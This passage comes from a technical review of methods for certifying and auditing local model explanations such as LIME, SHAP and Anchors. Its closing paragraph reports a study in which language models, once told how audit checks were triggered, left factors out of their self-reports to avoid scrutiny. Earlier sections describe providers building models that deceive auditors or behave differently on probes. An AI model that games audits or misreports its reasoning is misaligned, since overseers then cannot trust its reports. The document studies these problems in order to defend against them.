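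Sampling can miss a small pocket of violations. Suppose a surrogate fails only where five features are all in the top tenth of their range within the cube. This pocket fills 0.001% of the cube, so 1,000 uniform queries miss it 99% of the time. The estimated bound can still be close to 1 when the lowest fidelity found replaces f*, because the bound measures only how many sampled points lie near the lowest sampled one. If the queries miss the pocket, a second model without it would return the same outputs and get the same certificate.

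Passing the uniform search does support a weaker claim that doesn't depend on F. By the failing-share calculation, if Ecertify tries up to ten cubes with 1,000 uniform queries each, violations fill at most 0.53% of the accepted cube, with 95% confidence. This falls short of the original aim, which was to certify every point in the cube.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer a bound that doesn't require F. It uses only the gap between the two lowest fidelities found:

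(1 + gap ÷ ε)^(−d/2)

where d is the number of features. If the two lowest values are 0.800 and 0.801 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.62 for ten features but less than 0.01 for 100. It comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, and holds only in the limit as Q grows without end.

### A test with a known answer

To check the method's accuracy, Dhurandhar and colleagues constructed a function for which they knew the correct half-width. The function has three linear pieces, and the middle piece covers coordinates from −2 to 2, passes through the origin and makes an angle of 45 degrees with each axis. The surrogate is a plane with a slope of 0.75, θ is 0.75, and the correct half-width is 1/d.

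One example is a model that adds up its d inputs, paired with a surrogate that returns three quarters of the sum. The gap between them is a quarter of the sum, so fidelity falls below 0.75 when the sum is above 1 or below −1. The largest sum within a cube of half-width w is d·w, at the corner where every coordinate equals w. This exceeds 1 when w exceeds 1/d.

In a slightly oversized cube, the violations therefore all lie near two opposite corners. A random point rarely falls near either corner, because its positive and negative coordinates mostly cancel. The table shows how rare the violations are in ten dimensions, where the correct half-width is 0.1.

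| Half-width of the cube | Share of the cube that violates θ | Chance that 10,000 uniform queries all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 0.000009% | 99.9% |
| 0.142 | 0.003% | 76% |
| 0.160 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 0.200 | 0.5% | Practically 0 |

Uniform queries can thus reliably reject a cube of half-width 0.2, but they are unlikely to detect that a half-width of 0.12 is too large. Finding a violation in the cube of half-width 0.142 with 95% probability would take about 109,000 queries.

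The reported half-widths are nevertheless close to 0.1. The next table gives the averages over ten runs in ten dimensions. ZO⁺ is a comparison method that uses Ecertify's rules for resizing the cube but searches for violations with a general-purpose optimiser.

| Queries per cube | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
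| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The uniform search's average of 0.100 with 10,000 queries has a standard error of 0.016, so a single run is typically off by about 0.05, and some runs must have accepted cubes that were too large. The adaptive search's average of 0.142 with ten queries has a standard error of 0.12. In a cube of half-width 0.142, the lowest fidelity is 0.645, well below the promised 0.75.

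### What produces the right answer

It is harder to believe that the searches found the edge of the true region in 10,000 dimensions, where the correct half-width is 0.0001. Even in a cube ten times that wide, fewer than one uniform query in 10²¹ would find a violation. The adaptive search can't make up for this, because it never moves its centres and spreads its queries around them by only a ten-thousandth of the distance it is searching. Yet with ten queries per cube, the three searches reported averages between 0.00005 and 0.00006, and with 10,000 queries they reported about 0.00009.

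The cap in step 4 is a likely explanation. If the search starts from a half-width of 1, nearly every point in the first cube violates θ when d is 10,000. The smallest of the 10,000 coordinates of a random point is about 1/(d + 1) on average. The cap therefore falls to about 0.0001 after the first violation, whatever the correct answer is, and the later cubes are so small that the searches find no violations in them. A comparison by Dhurandhar and colleagues supports this explanation. Ecertify overestimated the half-width in high dimensions when they set the cap to the largest or the average distance instead of the smallest. They present the smallest distance as slightly conservative and more accurate.

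That accuracy may be specific to the test. The other slopes and thresholds tested, 0.5 and 0.9, also give a correct half-width of 1/d. If the surrogate always returned zero and θ were 0.75, the correct half-width would be 1/(4d). Starting from the same cube, Ecertify would probably still reach about 1/d because of the cap. The resulting cube would be four times too wide, and uniform queries would have no realistic chance of detecting the error in 10,000 dimensions.

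The estimated bounds don't reveal the problem. For 10,000 uniform queries in ten dimensions and ε = 0.01, the published estimate is 1.000, even when calculated with the true f*. For that to be correct, points within 0.01 of the minimum would have to fill at least 0.07% of the cube. For the function described above, they fill less than one part in ten trillion, so the actual probability of getting within 0.01 is below one in a million. The estimates also hardly change with the number of dimensions. With 100 uniform queries, they are 0.46 in one dimension and 0.45 in 10,000 dimensions, while the actual probability falls from at least 0.98 to practically zero. The bound from extreme value theory is lower, at 0.32 for 10,000 queries in ten dimensions, but still much too high.

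ZO⁺ did well in ten dimensions, where it averaged 0.100 with 100 queries per cube. Unlike random sampling, an optimiser can follow the falling fidelity towards a corner. In 10,000 dimensions, ZO⁺ needed 10,000 queries per cube to come close, and a run took 73 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for the uniform search and 88 seconds for the adaptive one.

### When the model's rate of change is known

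A user who knows how fast the model's output can change doesn't have to rely on luck. A model has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Suppose that the surrogate is linear with weights α and matches the model exactly at x₀. At a distance r from x₀, the model's output has moved by at most L·r and the surrogate's by at most ‖α‖·r. The gap between them is then at most (L + ‖α‖)·r, so fidelity is at least θ wherever

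r ≤ (1 − θ) ÷ (L + ‖α‖)

Dhurandhar and colleagues derive this result and suggest using the region as Ecertify's first accepted cube. Certifying this region takes no queries and has no failure probability. If the surrogate is slightly wrong at x₀, the region is smaller.

The certified region is, however, very conservative. For the summing model, L is √d and ‖α‖ is 0.75√d. The formula gives r = 0.143/√d, and the largest cube within that distance has a half-width of 0.143/d, a seventh of the correct one. In ten dimensions, that cube has less than a hundred-millionth of the true region's volume. The formula gives such a small region because it allows for the model and surrogate changing in opposite directions, although here they always change together. Using the Lipschitz constant of the gap itself, 0.25√d, would give a half-width of exactly 1/d.

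A sample of queries also cannot establish the constant L, because the steepest change seen in the sample is only a lower limit on it. A certificate based on that limit can be wrong for the same reason as Ecertify's. Some models have no finite constant. A decision tree's output jumps at every split, so this kind of certificate cannot be used for boosted trees, the type of model in two of the four tests on real data.

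### Results on images and tables

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their three searches by certifying LIME and SHAP explanations of neural networks on ImageNet and CIFAR10 (small photographs), and of boosted trees on HELOC (credit data with 23 features) and Arrhythmia (heart data). They chose five typical examples from each dataset. The searches were much faster than ZO⁺ and reached roughly the same half-widths in most cases. They recommend the uniform search for up to a few hundred features, the incremental search for about 1,000, and the adaptive search for tens of thousands.

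Nobody knows the correct half-widths for these models, so agreement between the searches is the only check on accuracy. This check is weak because all four methods use the same rule for the cap.

The trust regions for images are also small. Half-widths were around 0.00001 on ImageNet and below 0.001 on CIFAR10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004, so a certified cube around a photograph would contain no other image that such a file could store. The half-widths are of roughly the same order as one over the number of pixels. The cap alone would produce about that value from a starting half-width of 1, though this may be a coincidence.

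On the tabular data, the regions were large enough to contain other examples, and Dhurandhar and colleagues tested whether explanations could be reused. They picked a random HELOC example, computed and certified its LIME explanation, and removed every example in the certified region. They repeated this until no examples were left. About a tenth of the examples needed their own explanation, and the procedure took less than 20% of the queries needed to explain each example separately.

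The saving is less impressive because they counted an example as covered if the top 60% of its features, as ranked by LIME, were within the region, even if the rest were not. Such an example can lie outside the cube, where the certificate doesn't apply. The average fidelity of the reused explanations was above 0.75, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee for each example. When they required 80% of the features, the regions covered almost no other examples. HELOC has fewer than 7,000 training examples, and they expect better coverage in denser data.

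Second, the comparison assumes LIME's default of 5,000 queries for each separate explanation, but in these experiments LIME used 1,000 for tabular data. That is 20% of the default, so much of the saving would disappear if the comparison assumed 1,000 queries per separate explanation.

Another test measured whether LIME gives similar explanations within a region. For 22 certified examples, the certified explanation shared 85% of its top five features with explanations of covered examples, and 77% with those of random examples outside the region. The rank correlations were 0.74 and 0.61. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the difference in shared features is less than half a feature out of five.

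### Boxes that allow a few failures

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) uses a weaker requirement and can therefore prove more. Each region is a box with a lower and upper limit for each feature. Its purity is the share of its volume on which the surrogate matches the model within a chosen tolerance, and this share must reach a stated minimum. A typical requirement is 99% purity with 99% confidence.

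Finding the largest such box is very hard. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest volume takes a number of queries that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for ten features, about 185,000 for 20 and 155 million for 30. The search takes so many queries because many large boxes can fit around the same input while barely overlapping, so queries in one reveal little about the others.

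Their algorithm therefore settles for a large box that it can verify:

1. For each feature separately, find an interval in which the surrogate matches the model while all other features stay fixed.
2. Combine features into larger and larger groups, looking only within the intervals already found.
3. At each stage, draw random points and mark each one as a match or a mismatch. Then search for a box around the input that contains as many matches as possible and no mismatches.
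4. Draw fresh random points from that box. If all of them match, accept it. Otherwise, add the new mismatches to the list and search again.

For 99% purity and 99% confidence, a single test in the last step takes 459 points. Because the algorithm may test several boxes, it gives each later test a smaller share of the failure probability. The confidence therefore doesn't depend on an unknown distribution like Ecertify's F. An unlucky search can produce a small box but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

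Requiring only 99% of a box to meet the threshold allows a larger box than requiring all of it, and the difference in volume grows quickly with the number of features. For the summing model in ten dimensions, a cube can have a half-width of almost 0.22 before violations fill 1% of its volume. This is just over twice the largest half-width at which every point meets the threshold, and it gives the cube more than 2,000 times the volume. Purity also weights all parts of the box equally, so it can be 99% even if real applicants are concentrated in the 1% where the surrogate fails.

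When each feature has its own limits, they can also be rescaled if its units change, so the box covers the same range of incomes whether they are recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars. Ecertify's cube allows the same numerical change in every feature, so with w = 5, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars would cut the allowed change in income from $5,000 to $5. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their searches would also work for boxes with unequal sides, with some extra bookkeeping.

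### Certificates of stability

The stability certificates of Jin and colleagues certify only that a model's prediction stays the same when the model receives a few features beyond the selected ones. They don't measure how closely a surrogate matches the model. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable because there is nothing left to add, though it gives the user no information. Any selection is also stable if the model assigns every input the same class.

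The earlier method, MuS, comes from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023). It averages the model's scores over copies of the input with randomly hidden features. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, adding one can change the output only in the copies that show it, so each class's average score moves by at most λ. This explains the limit of two added features at λ = 0.25. Two can lower the leading class's average score by at most 0.5 and raise its rival's by at most 0.5. Since scores run from 0 to 1, even the largest possible lead can't guarantee that the prediction will survive a third added feature.

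A smaller λ extends the guarantee to more added features but lowers accuracy further. Jin and colleagues' sampling method, SCA, works for any attribution method and doesn't need this averaging. They found that mild averaging can still help, with a better balance between accuracy and stability than the heavy averaging MuS requires.

### Whether a larger region means a better explanation

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest comparing explainers by the size of their trust regions. In their tests, LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's, but the researchers don't conclude that LIME is better. For one HELOC example, LIME's fidelity at the explained input itself was 0.87, while SHAP typically achieves 1 there. The most important factor in SHAP's explanation was an external risk estimate, while the most important in LIME's were the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number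 of accounts in good standing. The researchers consider SHAP's explanation more informative about that applicant, although it applied to a smaller region. For another example, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had a small one.

The ranking can also depend on θ. Suppose a lender's model gives an approval score that rises steadily from 0.40 at an income of 30 thousand to 0.60 at 50 thousand, and is constant outside that range. An applicant earns 40 thousand. One surrogate is a line that matches the rise exactly, and the other always returns 0.50.

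| Threshold θ | Half-width for the line | Half-width for the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 35 | Unlimited |
| 0.95 | 15 | 5 |

At θ = 0.75 the constant has the larger region, although it does not show how income affects the score. The line's region is smaller because the line continues to rise where the model is flat. At the stricter threshold, the line has the larger region. A comparison of explainers by region size should therefore cover several thresholds and include a constant surrogate as a baseline. It should also use the same inputs for every explainer, because any surrogate has a larger region where the model is nearly flat.

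The shape of a region can be more informative than its size. Havasi and colleagues point out that a guarantee region can expose a feature that is wrongly given little importance in an explanation. If a surrogate gives age no weight but the box around a 40-year-old extends only from 39 to 41, the surrogate probably stops matching the model as age changes, and the lender should re-examine how age affects the model's output.

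## Auditing explanations with limited access to the model

A certificate for an average or a region assumes that the analyst can query the model on any input, and that the answers come from the model that makes the decisions. The lender's analyst can rely on both. A rejected applicant sees one decision and one explanation, and cannot test the surrogate on 738 other applications. A consumer group can collect decisions and explanations from many applicants, but it cannot choose who applies. A regulator may be able to send in test applications, but the lender could answer them with a different model.

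The lender also has a motive to mislead. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that prefers an explanation nobody can contest, because the true one might help the applicant prove discrimination in court. The law may still require the bank to give an explanation. American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

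In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider what an auditor can do about a dishonest provider. If the provider answers every query from a different model, no set of queries will reveal the deception, so they suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If the auditor already knows some true decisions, lying about decisions becomes risky, but the provider can still lie about explanations. The auditor can then check an anchor's stated precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule, which takes the usual 738 draws for a tolerance of 0.05.

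They add that such an auditor may do better to ignore the explanations. The auditor can test whether a model responds to the applicant's postcode by querying it with pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If the two decisions differ in 5% of all such pairs, a random sample of 59 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Regions, local loss and locality

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor in the consumer group's position. The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the real population, together with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each. The auditor can't make any further queries. Their analysis uses four definitions:

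- A local explanation of an input x is a region R around x and a simple classifier g that should match the model f inside R. For an anchor, R is a box and g always gives the explained class.
- The local loss is the share of the population within R on which g and f give different classes. It equals one minus the fidelity of g, measured on real inputs in the region.
- The explainability loss, L_γ, is the share of inputs whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses.
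- The locality, λ, is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

Suppose 90% of applicants receive explanations that are wrong for 2% of the people in their regions, and the other 10% receive explanations that are wrong for 40%. The average local loss is only 0.058. With γ = 0.2, the explainability loss is 0.10, which is the share of applicants with a bad explanation.

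The auditor has to estimate L_γ with two tolerances. One, ε₁, is relative and applies to the limit γ, and the other, ε₂, is absolute and applies to the share. An estimate A is accurate if

L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ ≤ A ≤ L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂

where the subscripts are the limits γ(1 + ε₁) and γ(1 − ε₁). With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05, A may be at most 0.05 below the share of explanations with a local loss of 0.25 or more, and at most 0.05 above the share with 0.15 or more.

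### The lower bound

Theorem 4.1 gives a number of data points that is too small. It assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3 and that λ is below ε₂². The population must also be "non-degenerate", which roughly means that at least one feature, such as income, varies continuously. Write ε for the larger tolerance. Then for every auditor there is a classifier and an explainer with locality λ such that, if

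n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

the auditor's estimate is inaccurate with probability at least 1/3. Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and the explainer uses only boxes and constant classifiers, as Anchors does. For small tolerances, the required data grow almost in proportion to 1/λ.

The proof uses c₀ = 1/2,592 and c₁ = 8. With both tolerances at 0.01, about 12,800 data points are too few if the regions contain one person in a million, and about 7.4 million are too few if they contain one in a billion.

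The auditor needs so much data because one data point per region is not enough. Suppose the regions don't overlap and everybody in a region receives the same explanation. Lender A's explanations are perfect in half of the regions and wrong for 40% of people in the others. Lender B's explanations are wrong for 20% of people in every region. With γ = 0.3, the explainability loss is 0.5 for lender A and 0 for lender B. But an auditor who sees one applicant per region finds that 20% of explanations contradict the decision in both cases.

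Two applicants in the same region provide some evidence, because the explanation is wrong about both in 8% of regions at lender A (half of 0.4²) and in 4% at lender B (0.2²). The proof constructs pairs of cases that are much harder to tell apart. With both tolerances at 0.01, each case uses a list of 24 possible local losses. The two lists have the same average, average square, and so on up to the average 23rd power, but a different number of their values exceed γ. A region with fewer than 24 data points therefore gives the auditor no information about which list the case uses.

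Such clusters are extremely rare when regions are small. If a region contains one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 applicants includes an average of 0.01 people from that region. If a million such regions cover the population, the sample includes about 50 pairs who share a region, and almost certainly no group of 24 who do.

The theorem implies that a hard case exists for every auditor, but not that every explainer is this hard to audit. An auditor who knew that the lender was either A or B could tell them apart with 100,000 applicants, because about 5,000 pairs would share a region.

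### The upper bound

Theorem 4.2 gives a number of data points that is always enough. There is an auditor that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on any population, classifier and explainer with locality λ, and its sample size is at most

Õ( 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The method is simple:

1. Split the data into two groups.
2. For each input in the smaller group, find the members of the larger group that fall in its region.
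3. If there are enough of them, calculate the share on which the explanation and the model disagree.
4. Report how many of the explanations tested this way have a share above γ.

The full formula can require an impractical amount of data when a region is small. With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = δ = 0.05, each tested region needs 2,233 data points. If every region contains at least 1% of the population, about 4.2 million data points are enough. If the smallest region contains one person in a million, the formula requires about 41 billion, roughly five times the number of people alive.

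These figures are sufficient, but the true requirement could be far lower. For regions of one in a million and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound is 12,800 and the upper bound is about 42 trillion (with γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05). The two theorems therefore show much more precisely how the requirement grows as regions shrink than how large it is. An auditor who can query the model freely avoids the problem by sampling directly inside the region, which takes 738 draws per explanation however small the region is.

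The third step also lets a dishonest provider avoid testing. The method skips explanations whose regions contain too few data points, so a lender could attach tiny regions to the explanations it wants to hide. The theorem rules this out by requiring enough data for the smallest region. An auditor with less data should at least report how many explanations went untested.

### How small regions are in practice

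Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions explanations cover are often far too small for an audit, especially when inputs have many features. They support this with an artificial population spread over the surfaces of three concentric spheres. The model gives the middle sphere one class and the other two spheres the opposite class. By Theorem 5.1, if an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear classifier, it either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, that share is less than one billionth.

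The proof requires the spheres to be so close together that, with 20 features, the radii of the outer two differ by about 0.00007%. A model that changes its decision over such a short distance everywhere in the population would be very strange. The theorem shows that a local linear explanation can require a tiny region, but not how often this happens with real models.

Their argument about real explainers is plausible but informal, because they don't measure the locality of any explainer. An image explanation that marks individual pixels fits one photograph, and they doubt its implied linear classifier would work on other natural photographs. Anchors for images cover other inputs, but these are unrealistic pictures with parts pasted in from elsewhere.

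Auditing is easier for tables with few features, because Anchors searches for rules that cover many people. The researchers accept that such anchors can be auditable. The lending rule that fixes four features covers one application in 16, so 10,000 random applications would include about 625 that satisfy it. Their statement that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits high-dimensional inputs much better, and for those they recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

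### What the framework leaves out

The framework doesn't cover methods based on Shapley values, because they don't provide a region or a local classifier. LIME and gradient methods don't state a region either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat them as if they implied one, but an auditor would need the provider to declare the region.

Passing the audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose nearly all of a lender's foreign applicants have lived at their address for less than two years, and nearly all others have lived at theirs longer. The model rejects people for being foreign, but the explanation gives short residence as the reason. The two rules give the same answer for almost everyone, so the local loss is close to zero even though the explanation hides discrimination. An auditor who could query made-up applicants, such as a foreigner who has lived at the same address for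 ten years, would find the difference quickly.

### Comparing people who receive the same explanation

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed two measures that also need only a sample of inputs, decisions and explanations:

- Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction.
- Sufficiency is the probability that an input receives the explained prediction if the explanation applies to it, even if the provider explained that input differently.

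For an anchor, this sufficiency equals precision on the real population. It differs from the score of the same name, which tests whether the features named in the explanation are enough to keep a model's output unchanged.

Consistency is easier to satisfy dishonestly. A lender could tell every rejected applicant "your credit history is short" and every approved applicant "your finances are sound". These explanations would be perfectly consistent but would reveal nothing about how the model works. If many approved applicants also had short credit histories, an auditor who could check the length of each history would expose the lender by testing sufficiency.

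To estimate consistency, the auditor takes each person in the sample, finds the others with the same explanation and calculates the share of them with the same decision. Anyone whose explanation is unique scores 0. The estimate is the average of these scores. Suppose three rejected applicants and one approved applicant receive the explanation "income below 40,000", and a fifth applicant receives an explanation nobody else has. The three rejected applicants score 2/3 each and the other two score 0, so the estimate is 0.40.

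The estimator therefore needs explanations that repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p · e^(−(n − 1)q) )²

where the sum runs over all possible explanations, p is the share of people who receive the explanation and q is the share to whom it applies. For consistency, q equals p. If 1,000 explanations are equally common, 5,000 people keep the typical error below 0.03. With 500 people, the bound is about 0.6, too large to be of any use.

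They tested this with decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true consistency and sufficiency were 1. Each leaf of a tree gives a different explanation. A tree with 64 leaves needed few samples for an accurate estimate, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach even 0.90. In a test on film reviews, an explainer that highlighted every word of a review never repeated an explanation, so its estimate was 0 although its true score was 1.

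A low score can therefore mean that the explanations are bad or merely that they are varied. No estimator can always tell these two cases apart. Dasgupta and colleagues show that when every explanation is unique, an explainer with a true score of 1 can produce exactly the same data as one with a true score of 0.5.

One remedy is to treat similar explanations as identical, but the estimated consistency then depends heavily on how the auditor groups them. SHAP has perfect consistency in theory, because its weights add up to the model's output minus a constant. On the Adult census data, its estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original weights and 0.95 after rounding them to one decimal place. On data about medieval manuscripts, the same rounding gave only 0.05, while keeping just the sign of each weight gave 0.71. The auditor should choose the grouping before seeing the scores, for the same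 reason that they should choose a neighbourhood beforehand.

### Proving that the explainer ran correctly

ExpProof lets a lender's customer check an explanation without collecting other people's data or seeing the model. It combines a cryptographic commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. For the commitment, the lender publishes a code that reveals nothing about the model's weights but matches only those weights, so the lender can't swap the model later. The proof shows the customer that the lender carried out a stated calculation on the committed weights, also without revealing them.

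The lender makes the commitment once. For each application, it then sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. The proof covers these steps:

1. The lender and the customer each contribute a random number, and a fixed formula turns the two into LIME's perturbations. The lender commits to its number beforehand, so it can't pick perturbations that produce a convenient explanation.
2. The committed model gives the stated decision for the applicant and the stated answers for the perturbations.
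3. The surrogate is very close to the best fit for those answers.
4. The explanation lists the surrogate's largest weights.

Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow, so the lender proves the third step using a companion to the fitting problem, called its dual. Any valid solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the error a surrogate can achieve. If the error of the lender's surrogate is within a small margin of that limit, no other surrogate can be much better.

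Yadav and colleagues measured the overhead on three income and credit datasets with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. LIME used 300 perturbations. The table also includes BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for the nearest point with a different decision and explains the model there.

| Model | Explainer | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size |
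|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

These figures are for LIME with normally distributed perturbations and no distance weights. The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes for a neural network. The customer's share of the work is negligible, and a lender could spend a minute or two on each rejected applicant. But the networks have fewer than 1,000 weights each, and the published timings are for 300 perturbations, only 6% of LIME's default for tabular data. When Yadav and colleagues used 5,000 perturbations, fidelity rose in every case.

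### Correct computation is not fidelity

A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME as stated, but not that LIME's surrogate matches the model. Even if the best linear surrogate agrees with the model on only 60% of the neighbourhood, the lender can prove that it computed that surrogate correctly. Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity in a separate experiment by comparing the surrogate with the model on 1,000 points near each input, but the customer receives no proof of that score.

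The same tools could in principle certify fidelity too. The protocol already proves the model's answers on random perturbations that the lender can't choose. If the lender also proved the model's answers on 738 fresh perturbations and how many of them agree with the explanation, the customer would have an ordinary fidelity certificate for a hidden model. The lender would have to prove 1,038 model answers on perturbations instead of 300, so the proof would probably take considerably longer.

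A commitment also doesn't prevent a lender from using a model built to deceive. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions while its explanations look harmless. A model that behaves differently on LIME's artificial perturbations poses the same problem. The lender could commit to either kind of model and produce a valid proof for every explanation. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model, which their system doesn't include.

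### Proposals from 2026

Some newer work tries to reduce the auditor's dependence on the provider without requiring the provider to publish the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) combines a committed database with private information retrieval, which lets the auditor look up an entry without revealing which one. Because the provider doesn't know which entries the auditor is reading, it can't prepare special answers for them.

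*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes protocols for certifying a model owner's claim about what share of generated inputs meets a yes/no criterion. Because each evaluation may take substantial resources, the owner carries out the many evaluations that the claim requires, and the auditor checks far fewer. If the criterion is that the surrogate and the model assign an input the same class, the certified share is a fidelity score.

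Auditors with a limited budget also have to decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies explanations in which a language model reports how much each factor influenced its answer. If the chance of a check depends on the report, the model can sometimes avoid scrutiny by leaving out a factor. The paper proposes reserving a small part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report, which removes the incentive to hide factors without increasing the total number of checks. In tests on four benchmarks, five language models followed these incentives when the instructions stated them explicitly, but did not reliably infer them on their own.
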